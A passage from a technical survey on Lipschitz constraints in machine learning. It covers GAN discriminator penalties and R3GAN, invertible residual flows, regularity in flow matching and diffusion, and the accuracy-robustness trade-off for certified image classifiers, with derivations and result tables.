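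A generator can still learn from a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance poorly, because training requires only the direction in which the critic's output rises. If the critic's slope is half as steep as it should be everywhere, the gradient still points the same way, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the difference in size.

The table gives a more direct reason to doubt that the Wasserstein distance matters. The gradient penalty worked better with the standard loss than with the Wasserstein loss, and spectral normalisation gave good results without the Wasserstein loss.

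The two-point example explains how this is possible. Suppose the discriminator's logit, its output before conversion to a probability, must be K-Lipschitz. Under the standard loss, the best such logit is K|θ|/2 at the real point and −K|θ|/2 at the generated one. If the generator maximises log D, its loss falls at the rate

K / (1 + exp(−K|θ|/2))

as the generated point moves towards the real one. This rate is between K/2 and K at every distance, so the generator always has a usable gradient. A limited slope is enough to prevent the failure that motivated WGAN, whichever of the two losses is used.

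### Why the slope should fall to zero

A usable gradient does not guarantee that training will settle down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the two-point example with the simplest possible discriminator, whose logit is ψx for a single trained number ψ. The correct solution is θ = ψ = 0. Near it, training the standard GAN with very small steps follows

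θ′ = ψ/2 and ψ′ = −θ/2,

where the primes denote rates of change. These equations describe a circle. When the generated point reaches the real one, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the point out the other side. With steps of finite size taken by both networks at once, the circle becomes an outward spiral. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps.

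WGAN has a similar problem. Its best critic has slope 1 or −1, depending on which side of zero the generated point lies, so the slope must flip when the point crosses zero. With a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic steps, the generator keeps overshooting. WGAN-GP doesn't converge in this example either, because its penalty pulls the slope's magnitude back towards 1 even when the generated data match the real data exactly. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has still worked well in practice.

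Their remedy is to penalise any slope at all:

R₁ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real images,

R₂ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated images,

where D now stands for the logit. In the two-point example, either penalty changes the second equation to ψ′ = −θ/2 − γψ. The eigenvalues of the system become −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼), whose real parts are negative for every positive γ, so training converges. At γ = 1 both eigenvalues are −½ and the rotation disappears.

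Mescheder and colleagues extended the convergence proof to general GANs under certain assumptions, but only for training that starts close enough to the solution. In their experiments, R₁ regularisation alone let them train GANs on all ImageNet classes and on faces 1,024 pixels wide, where unregularised training soon collapsed.

The R₁ and R₂ penalties push the discriminator's slope toward zero, which conflicts with the original duality argument for a Lipschitz critic with a slope of one. The reason for the penalties is that a discriminator should be flat once it can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones. Like the smoothness penalties for transformers, they reduce the slope at particular inputs but don't guarantee a bound at others.

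### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined both penalties with a loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises, the average of

−log(1 + exp(D(G(z)) − D(x)))

over pairs of a real and a generated image. The loss depends only on how much more real the discriminator finds one image than the other. With the standard loss, a generator can do well by moving all its images just past the same part of the boundary between real and fake, which leads to mode collapse. Comparing its images with individual real ones removes this shortcut.

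Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss does not always converge by itself, but converges near the solution when combined with R₁ or R₂. They test the combinations on StackedMNIST, whose images each contain three digits and so come in 1,000 kinds. The last column measures how unevenly the generated images are spread over those kinds, with 0 meaning perfectly even.

| Loss and penalties | Kinds of image produced | Unevenness (KL divergence) |
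|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Standard, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, R₁ only | Diverged | – |
| Standard, R₁ only | Diverged | – |

Training with R₁ alone diverged, even though the theorem covers that case. The theorem applies only near the solution, and the generator is far from it early in training. During that period the discriminator's slope on generated images grew out of control, which R₂ prevents.

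The stable loss allowed Huang and colleagues to remove the many special tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2019, and modernise its architecture to make R3GAN. In short training runs on 256-pixel photographs of faces (FFHQ), removing the tricks raised FID from 7.5 to 12.5, the new loss lowered it to 11.7, and the new architecture lowered it to 7.0. Most of the measured improvement came from the architecture, although Huang and colleagues argue that they needed the stable loss to change it.

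The next table compares the fully trained R3GAN with the best diffusion models in the paper's comparison, excluding those distilled to run in a few steps. A diffusion model runs its network many times to turn noise into an image gradually, while a GAN runs its generator once.

| Dataset | R3GAN FID | Diffusion FID | Diffusion network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| FFHQ, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
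| FFHQ, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

StyleGAN-XL has a lower FID on three of these datasets, including 1.52 on ImageNet. Its discriminator and FID each use a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which gives StyleGAN-XL an advantage that may not reflect better images.

R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of diffusion models. Its recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, was 0.59 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

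### Attention in GANs

R3GAN contains no attention layers, but earlier GANs did. In the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN, 2018), Han Zhang and colleagues added dot-product attention to the generator and discriminator so that distant parts of an image could influence each other. They also applied spectral normalisation to the generator as well as the discriminator, and lowered the best published FID on 128-pixel ImageNet from 27.6 to 18.7.

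The slope of dot-product attention can grow with the length of its input vectors as well as with its weights, so normalising the weights does not give it a global Lipschitz constant. SAGAN's discriminator has a finite Lipschitz constant only because pixel values are bounded, which limits the length of the vectors that reach the attention layer.

ViTGAN, which Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses transformers for both the generator and the discriminator. Its discriminator uses the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues, with shared query and key weights. Lee and colleagues found that fixing the spectral norm of every weight matrix at one slowed training too much, so they fixed each norm at its initial value instead. They also saw training fail with the R₁ penalty alone, as Huang and colleagues note.

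Huang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 FIDs of 6.66 for ViTGAN, 9.26 for TransGAN (an earlier transformer GAN), and 2.42 for a version of StyleGAN2, which is convolutional. ViTGAN showed that a GAN can train with Lipschitz attention, but it did not show that attention produces better images than convolutions on a small dataset.

### GANs and diffusion models in 2026

By 2026, diffusion models and the closely related flow models had replaced GANs in most large image generators. R3GAN's results do not change this, because Huang and colleagues tested ImageNet only up to 64 pixels and did not try text-to-image generation. Their comparison also omits a stronger diffusion model that Tero Karras and colleagues published in 2023. That model reached an FID of about 1.3 on 64-pixel ImageNet, although it needs dozens of network runs per image.

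GANs still have the advantage of speed, and R3GAN has made them a more credible baseline. For example, *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) compares flow and diffusion models with a GAN that uses R3GAN's loss and both of its gradient penalties.

Discriminators also help speed up diffusion models. In adversarial diffusion distillation, which Axel Sauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a pretrained diffusion model learns to produce an image in one to four steps. A discriminator trained with an R₁ penalty pushes the model to make those images realistic.

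## Invertible flows and diffusion models

Unlike GAN training, which mainly constrains the discriminator, invertible flows constrain the generator itself, because a residual layer with a small enough Lipschitz constant always has an inverse. The same limit makes it hard for the generator to produce well-separated clusters of data. Diffusion models avoid much of this difficulty by applying a network many times, but the function the network has to learn can become very steep close to the data.

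### Invertible residual networks

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) showed that a residual layer F(x) = x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Under this condition, two different inputs cannot share an output. If F(x) = F(y), then x − y = f(y) − f(x), and the right-hand side is shorter than the left unless x = y. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, f(x) = 5x has a Lipschitz constant of 5, but x + 5x is still invertible.

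There is usually no formula for the inverse. To recover x from an output y, one starts with x₀ = y and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = y − f(xₖ).

The true input satisfies x = y − f(x), so each step multiplies the distance from x by at most c. After n steps the error is at most

cⁿ/(1 − c) · ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

Guaranteeing an error smaller than a thousandth of the first step takes 11 iterations for c = 0.5, 88 for c = 0.9 and 536 for c = 0.98. Real networks usually need fewer. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) applies these layers to inverse problems, which involve recovering an object from indirect measurements. In its experiments, 10 to 20 iterations were mostly enough.

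The constraint also limits how much the layer and its inverse can stretch distances. F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + c, and its inverse has a constant of at most 1/(1 − c). For c = 0.9, these limits are 1.9 and 10. The layer reaches the first limit if f(x) = 0.9x and the second if f(x) = −0.9x.

Behrmann and colleagues built f from ordinary layers, rescaled each weight matrix to a spectral norm below 1, and checked the exact norms after training. Their image classifiers performed about as well as ordinary residual networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues applied the same theorem to contractive L2 attention to obtain invertible attention layers.

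### Computing likelihoods

An invertible network can also assign a probability density to any image, which a GAN cannot do. If F maps images to Gaussian noise with density q, the density of an image x is

log p(x) = log q(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J is the Jacobian of F. The determinant measures how much F expands volume near x. To generate an image, one draws random noise and applies the inverse of F. Models of this kind are called normalizing flows.

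Computing the determinant directly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Most flows avoid this by restricting the architecture so that the Jacobian has a simple structure. Behrmann and colleagues used the Lipschitz limit instead. If A is the Jacobian of f, then

log det(I + A) = tr(A) − tr(A²)/2 + tr(A³)/3 − …,

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The series converges because A has spectral norm below 1. For a random vector v whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀAᵏv equals tr(Aᵏ), so a few products of vectors with A give an estimate of each term.

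Stopping the series early introduces a bias. Behrmann and colleagues reported that 5 to 10 terms kept the bias below 0.001 bits per dimension (the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value). But their worst-case formula allows an error of 0.27 bits per dimension for a single layer with c = 0.9 and ten terms. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* that the bias became substantial in more expressive networks. Training then improved the biased estimate without improving the true likelihood.

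Chen and colleagues removed the bias by stopping the series at random, a method known as Russian roulette. Their method always computes the first three terms, then flips a coin before each further term to decide whether to stop. It multiplies the fourth term by 2, the fifth by 4 and so on, to make up for the runs that stop earlier. The expected result equals the full series, and a run computes four terms on average. The drawback is that computation and memory vary from run to run.

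With no bias to control, Chen and colleagues could raise the limit on each spectral norm from 0.90 to 0.98. For a block with three weight matrices, this increases the limit on the inverse's Lipschitz constant from 3.7 to 17. They also changed the activation to LipSwish, z·sigmoid(βz)/1.1, where β is a trained positive number. The likelihood contains first derivatives of the network, so its gradient contains second derivatives. Many activations have second derivatives near zero where their slope is one, but LipSwish remains curved where its slope is near one.

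The next table gives test results in bits per dimension, where lower is better. Glow is a flow with a restricted Jacobian.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.05 | 3.35 | 4.09 |
| Invertible residual network | 1.05 | 3.45 | – |
| Residual Flow | 0.97 | 3.28 | 4.01 |

These were among the best results for flows in 2019, although Flow++ reached 3.09 on CIFAR-10 with a better way of handling whole-number pixel values. The diffusion and flow-matching models that large image generators now use do not require each layer to be invertible.

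### Why separated clusters need a steep generator

Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant K turns Gaussian noise into data, and the data form two clusters whose nearest points are a distance D apart. Two noise vectors that end up in different clusters must be at least D/K apart. Because the generator is continuous, it maps some of the noise between them to points in the gap between the clusters.

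Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to calculate how much of the noise this affects. The inequality states that, among regions containing a given share of Gaussian noise, a half-space has the least noise close to its boundary. It follows that if the generator sends equal shares to the two clusters, the share of samples in the gap is at least

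2Φ(D/(2K)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this minimum for D = 10.

| K | Samples between the clusters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9999% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The minimum does not depend on the number of dimensions. A generator can put fewer samples in the gap by sampling one cluster more often, but it then produces the clusters in the wrong proportions.

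If the clusters have no sharp edges, a finite Lipschitz constant can be enough, but it may have to be very large. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −m and m and standard deviation 1, an increasing function that turns standard Gaussian noise into the mixture sends 0 to 0 by symmetry. Its slope at 0 is the noise density divided by the data density at that point, which is exp(m²/2). Salmona and colleagues prove that no generator can reproduce the mixture exactly with a smaller constant, however many noise inputs it has. The required constant is about 90 for m = 3 and 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10.

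They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from such mixtures. A VAE learns to compress data into noise-like codes and decode them again. At m = 10, the VAE put many samples between the two clusters, while the GAN avoided the gap but missed parts of the clusters. The diffusion model reproduced the mixture well.

When spectral normalisation kept the generator's Lipschitz constant K at or below 1, the GAN produced only one of the two clusters. Salmona and colleagues also used a penalty to steer K towards 5, 15 or 25 instead. As K rose, the GAN began to produce both clusters, but it also became more prone to mode collapse. They describe this as a trade-off between what a generator can represent and how stably it trains.

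They found similar behaviour with noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 7. The VAE and GAN failed to reproduce the noisy images, while the diffusion model kept the two groups apart but got their proportions wrong. All three models did better on the full sets of 3s and 7s in MNIST, which are less clearly separated.

The diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this was possible because a diffusion model applies its network many times. A thousand steps that each stretch distances by about 5% together stretch them by a factor of about 10²¹. The model also adds fresh noise at each step, which gives it more randomness for separating the clusters.

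It is unclear how much this limit matters for photographs. Salmona and colleagues say that nobody knows whether natural images form well-separated clusters, and that the success of GANs on faces may indicate that images of faces do not.

### The same limit for invertible networks

Invertible networks face a stricter limit, because their inverses must be continuous too. A continuous map with a continuous inverse cannot split one region into two or open a hole in it. Gaussian noise covers all of space, which is connected and has no holes, so an invertible network cannot turn it exactly into two separate clusters or a ring.

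Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that as the generated distribution approaches the distribution of such data, the Lipschitz constant of either the generator or its inverse must grow without limit. They note that a flow that is easy to invert accurately on a computer needs both constants to be small, so it cannot represent such data well.

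If each residual function in an L-layer Residual Flow has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, the generator has a constant of at most 1/(1 − c)ᴸ. This bound is large, 10¹⁰ for c = 0.9 and ten layers, but the generator can reach it only if every layer stretches the same direction by its maximum amount. In two-dimensional tests by Cornish and colleagues, a ten-layer flow left visible bridges of probability outside the data, while a 100-layer flow did better.

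Continuously indexed flows (CIFs) address this problem by letting each layer shift and rescale its input by amounts that depend on a random vector u. Noise that would otherwise land in a gap can then be mapped elsewhere. The next table compares average log-likelihoods on test data, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Residual Flow, 10 layers | Residual Flow, 100 layers | CIF version, 10 layers |
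|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (electricity use) | −2.73 | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| HEPMASS (particle physics) | −20.68 | −16.67 | −13.74 |
| BSDS300 (image patches) | 123.5 | 148.1 | 160.5 |

The ten-layer CIF has about a tenth of the parameters of the 100-layer flow. However, its likelihood can no longer be computed exactly and has to be estimated by sampling u. The random vector also helped another type of flow that has no Lipschitz limit, so the limit may not account for the whole improvement.

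### Following a differential equation

In the simplest form of flow matching, training draws a noise vector ξ, a data point z and a time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point

x = (1 − t)ξ + tz.

The network receives x and t and learns to predict the velocity z − ξ. Many pairs of noise and data pass through the same point, so the best possible prediction v(x, t) is the average velocity there. To generate a sample, one starts from random noise at t = 0 and follows the differential equation

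x′ = v(x, t)

to t = 1 in small steps. A diffusion model can follow a similar equation or add some noise at each step.

A Lipschitz condition guarantees that the differential equation takes each starting point to exactly one result. Without one, solutions that start at the same point can differ. For example, x′ = √|x| has a solution that starts at x = 0 and stays there forever, and another that starts at the same point and follows x = t²/4. This is possible because the square root is infinitely steep at zero.

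If the velocity v has Lipschitz constant L in x, the distance between two solutions grows at a rate of at most L times that distance. After time T, the distance is at most exp(LT) times its starting value, or about 148 times for L = 5 and T = 1. Two solutions that start at the same point therefore never separate. An error of size e in the velocity at every moment can move the result by up to e(exp(LT) − 1)/L, which is about 29e for the same L and T.

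Exponential growth is only an upper limit. The equation x′ = −5x also has L = 5, but it brings solutions together, so an initial error shrinks by a factor of 148. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, therefore relies on a one-sided condition,

(x − y)·(v(x, t) − v(y, t)) ≤ L(t) ‖x − y‖²,

in which L(t) can be negative. The left-hand side is positive when the two solutions are moving apart. The distance between them grows by at most the exponential of the integral of L(t), which takes account of periods when solutions converge.

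### Steepness near the data

For the simple form of flow matching above, the ideal velocity is

v(x, t) = (m(x, t) − x)/(1 − t),

where m(x, t) is the average of the data points that could lie at the end of a path through x at time t. Two one-dimensional examples show how this field can become steep as t approaches 1. In the first, every data point is 0. In the second, half of the data points are −1 and half are 1.

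| t | Slope of v, all data at 0 | Slope of v at x = 0, data at −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 890 |
| 0.99 | −100 | 989,900 |

The negative slopes in the first example do not harm accuracy. By t = 0.99, the ordinary Lipschitz bound allows an error to grow 100-fold, but the error actually shrinks 100-fold. In the second example, paths on either side of 0 separate sharply. This is unavoidable because no Lipschitz function can map Gaussian noise onto two points. An error near 0 can send a sample to the wrong point, but that point is still valid data.

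Both effects can occur in high-dimensional data. Photographs are thought to lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. The velocity field has to compress noise onto this set, so it has steep negative slopes in directions pointing away from the set. It has steep positive slopes where nearby paths lead to different parts of the set.

A training set is an extreme case because its points are isolated. *Tackling the Singularities at the Endpoints of Time Intervals in Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that for such data the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, cannot be Lipschitz all the way to zero noise. If it were, following the equation from the data towards noise would give one path per data point, and a finite number of paths can't produce a Gaussian distribution. The paper concludes that solutions may not be unique. In the two examples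 above, uniqueness fails only when one starts exactly at a data point and moves towards noise, while paths that start from noise remain unique until t = 1.

### Lipschitz conditions in theories of sampling

Mathematical guarantees for these models have often depended on the assumption that the velocity or score is sufficiently regular. Stéphanovitch lists 13 earlier analyses that bound the 2-Wasserstein distance between generated and real data. Seven assume a regularity condition in x or t without proving it for the data they consider.

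Stéphanovitch proves such conditions for data with a density of the form exp(−u(x) + a(x)). The function u must curve upwards at least as strongly as a fixed parabola, which prevents the data from spreading too far. The function a can be rough but must satisfy |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖^β for some β between 0 and 1. The velocity's slope in x then grows no faster than C/(1 − t), and its rate of change in t no faster than C/(1 − t)², apart from a factor that depends on the size of x. Neither constant depends on the number of dimensions.

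The integral of the one-sided constant L(t) also stays finite, so the complete map from noise to data has a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant can grow exponentially with K, and in general this growth is unavoidable. For example, the mixture of Gaussians at −m and m meets the conditions with K = m, and by the argument of Salmona and colleagues, its map must have a Lipschitz constant of at least exp(m²/2).

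These estimates determine how to choose the step sizes. Stéphanovitch makes each step a fixed fraction of the remaining time, so the steps shrink as the field becomes steeper, and stops shortly before t = 1. With N steps in d dimensions, the error from using finite steps is at most proportional to √d/N, apart from logarithmic factors. Imperfect training adds further error.

The theorem requires the data to have a density in the full space, which excludes data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional set. It also assumes that the trained network satisfies the same kind of regularity bounds as the ideal velocity, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

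Other recent work allows less regular data but gives weaker results. Stéphanovitch reports that Beyler and Bach (2025) derive a Lipschitz bound for the score by assuming that the data are bounded, which allows lower-dimensional sets. The resulting constants are very large. Zhou and Liu (2025) also assume bounded data, and their bound on the velocity's slope grows like d/(1 − t)³. The slope in the example with data at −1 and 1 grows at the same rate in t.

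### Steepness in time

A network can also be steep in its time input, even where it is almost flat in x. Diffusion papers usually run time in the opposite direction, with data at t = 0 and noise increasing with t. The noisy image is

x = α(t)x₀ + σ(t)ξ, with α² + σ² = 1,

and the network usually predicts the noise ξ. The best prediction is −σ(t) times the score. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, showed that its derivative with respect to t typically becomes infinite at t = 0.

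The simplest example uses standard Gaussian data. The noisy data then have the same distribution at every t, the score is −x, and the ideal network outputs σ(t)x. Its slope in x is σ(t), which never exceeds 1. But if the noise variance is t, so that σ(t) = √t, the slope in t is x/(2√t). For x = 1, this is 5 at t = 0.01 and 50 at t = 0.0001. Common noise schedules, including linear and cosine, behave this way near t = 0.

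Uniqueness of solutions requires the velocity to be Lipschitz in x but only continuous in t, so steep changes in time do not threaten it. They can still cause numerical errors, because a solver relies on the velocity changing little during each step. Yang and colleagues also argue that a smooth network has trouble fitting very rapid changes near t = 0 without losing accuracy at other times. In a standard diffusion model (DDPM) trained on faces, they measured very large changes per unit of time at low noise levels.

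The proposed remedy, E-TSDM, divides the first 100 time steps into five groups of 20 and gives the network the first time value of the group at every step in it. The network's output therefore cannot vary with time within a group, though it can jump between groups. The noise level in the rest of the sampling formula still changes at every step. Training and sampling take no longer than before.

On 256-pixel faces, this lowered FID from 9.50 to 6.62 with a linear noise schedule, but only from 27.17 to 26.08 with a cosine schedule. The table shows FID for two fast solvers, third-order DPM-Solver and DDIM.

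| Solver | Network runs | DDPM | E-TSDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM-Solver | 20 | 21.9 | 17.0 |
| DPM-Solver | 50 | 24.5 | 13.5 |
| DDIM | 50 | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| DDIM | 200 | 23.2 | 13.7 |

When the solver took more steps, images from the ordinary model got worse, while those from the model with shared time values improved. Yang and colleagues suspect that the smoother network explains this but did not verify it. They also added small disturbances to partly noisy images. At one disturbance size, the resulting error in the predicted clean image was 42% larger for DDPM than for E-TSDM, so sharing time values seems to have reduced sensitivity to x as well as to t.

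FID rose with only two groups, because each time value had to cover too many noise levels, and the benefit disappeared with 100, because every step had its own value again. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising the derivative with respect to time, which helped slightly but required extra computation. Changing the noise schedule to remove the singularity gave inconsistent results, because it left the first steps with too little noise to predict accurately. They did not test E-TSDM on large text-to-image models, and they warn that sharing time values could make such models less effective.

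## What the constraint costs across the cases, and whether the cost is inherent

A Lipschitz constraint can certify a classifier's predictions, stabilize GAN training or make a flow invertible. The table compares these uses and their drawbacks.

| Case | Where the limit applies | Norm | Guaranteed? | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz feedforward layers | Each layer | Euclidean | Yes, apart from numerical error | A known bound for the whole network | Extra computation in training, sometimes at inference |
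| Certified image classifiers | The map from image to logits | Euclidean | Yes, apart from numerical error | A certificate from one evaluation | 57% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 84% for an unconstrained network |
| Ordinary self-attention | Token length | Euclidean | Only for tokens up to that length | A limit on how steep the layer can be | Bounds too large for certificates |
| Redesigned attention | Mostly the attention scores | Euclidean or maximum | Usually, for given weights | Steadier training | Bounds still too large, or a higher loss if the layer's constant is at most one |
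| Language models with an enforced bound | Every weight matrix | RMS | Yes, apart from numerical error | Stable training without normalisation layers | 21% accuracy instead of 39%, or a bound of 10²⁶⁴ |
| Transformers with smoothness penalties | Sensitivity near the training examples | Varies | No | Higher accuracy under weak attacks | Usually a little clean accuracy |
| GAN discriminators | The discriminator's slope | Euclidean | With spectral normalisation, but not with gradient penalties | Usable gradients for the generator | Extra gradient computation for the penalties |
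| Invertible flows | The function inside each residual layer | Euclidean | Yes | An inverse and a likelihood | Many layers, and difficulty with separated clusters |
| Diffusion and flow matching | Usually nothing in training, but theories assume a limit | Euclidean | No | Unique solutions and error estimates | Short steps near the data |

The constraint has three possible drawbacks: lost accuracy, extra computation or data, and bounds too loose to use. They can occur separately. For example, L2 attention predicted text about as well as ordinary attention and ran almost as fast, but its bounds are too large for certificates. Orthogonal layers have tight bounds but need more computation, although the update rule of Hu and colleagues has reduced the extra computation.

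A loose bound can also reduce accuracy, as in contractive L2 attention, because keeping the bound under the limit forces the true Lipschitz constant far below it. This may partly explain why Newhouse and colleagues found poor accuracy in language models with small bounds, but nobody knows how large the true constants of the accurate models are.

Some loss of performance is unavoidable when the size of the output matters. A generator with a small Lipschitz constant cannot turn Gaussian noise into well-separated clusters, whatever its architecture. A classifier's prediction depends only on which logit is largest. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing all the logits by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same predictions. The Lipschitz constraint alone therefore cannot lower a classifier's accuracy.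 The open question is how accurate a classifier can be if it must also have margins wide enough to certify.

### A problem on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

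The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features is about 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average to about −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its accuracy of 95%, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

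No combination of the features avoids the conflict. When an example's strong feature is correct, the attack makes its weak features point to the wrong label, so it looks just like an unattacked example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, which can be right for only one of them. To reach 99% accuracy, it must be right on at least four-fifths of the 5% of unattacked examples whose strong feature is wrong, so it is wrong on at least four-fifths of the attacked examples whose strong feature is correct.

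If the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they hold even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

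However, the conflict depends on measuring the attack in the maximum norm. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of 6, while reversing the strong feature moves it only 2. The sum of the weak features divided by 100 is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, with mean 3y and standard deviation 1. Its sign is correct for 99.9% of examples, and for 97.7% it is correct with a certified radius of at least 1. The same distribution therefore allows both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy at that radius.

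Tsipras and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training on subsets of real image datasets. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. They suggest that robust training prevents a network from using features that are informative but easy to disturb.

### Gaps between classes in real images

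Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020) tested whether real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness. A classifier can be correct within distance ε of every image only if images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. The researchers measured the smallest distances between differently labeled images, using the maximum norm and a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

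| Dataset | Gap needed for the usual attack size (2ε) | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The gap exceeds the necessary 2ε in every dataset, and in CIFAR-10 it is more than three times that size.

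If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, the following classifier is correct within distance r of the data. Let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the smallest fᵢ. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other fᵢ is at least 2. A change of size r alters each fᵢ by at most 1, so no other fᵢ can fall below f_y.

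Yang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of smoothness near the data. But the distance from an input to a set never changes by more than the input does, so each fᵢ also has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For clearly separated classes, even a global Lipschitz limit doesn't in principle force a loss of accuracy. This argument doesn't apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because normally distributed features can take any value, so its classes overlap.

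The measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A larger collection could contain closer pairs, or images that people label inconsistently. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that such pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain hardly any.

They then measured what training achieves in practice. The attacks below use ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output near each training image. The last column gives the largest slope that a search found near each test image, averaged over the images.

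| Training | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

Adversarial training and TRADES classified the training images accurately even under attack, but their accuracy under attack was only about half as high on new images. Dropout narrowed this gap. A low slope alone was not enough to make a network robust. The gradient penalty reached nearly the same slope as adversarial training but only half the accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which either leave the network too steep or generalise poorly.

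### Decision boundaries and the choice of loss

1-Lipschitz networks can also have complicated boundaries between classes. For two classes, the signed distance from an input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function however jagged the boundary is. This function also gives the best possible certificates for that boundary, because each certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction.

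Béthune and colleagues describe networks that can approximate this function to any accuracy. They trained one 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a nearly fractal, snowflake-shaped boundary. Another learned randomly assigned labels for the CIFAR-100 training images with 99.96% accuracy.

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to cross-entropy's default temperature of 1, which is too high for training to focus on errors. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout.

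At very high temperatures, training instead maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for a misclassified image. The best function by this measure is the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, and it can be a poor classifier even when the classes do not overlap. Consider four points on a line:

| Position | Class | Share of its class | Output of the best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
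| 0 | A | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | B | 60% | −1 |
| 10 | A | 60% | 8 |
| 11 | B | 40% | 7 |

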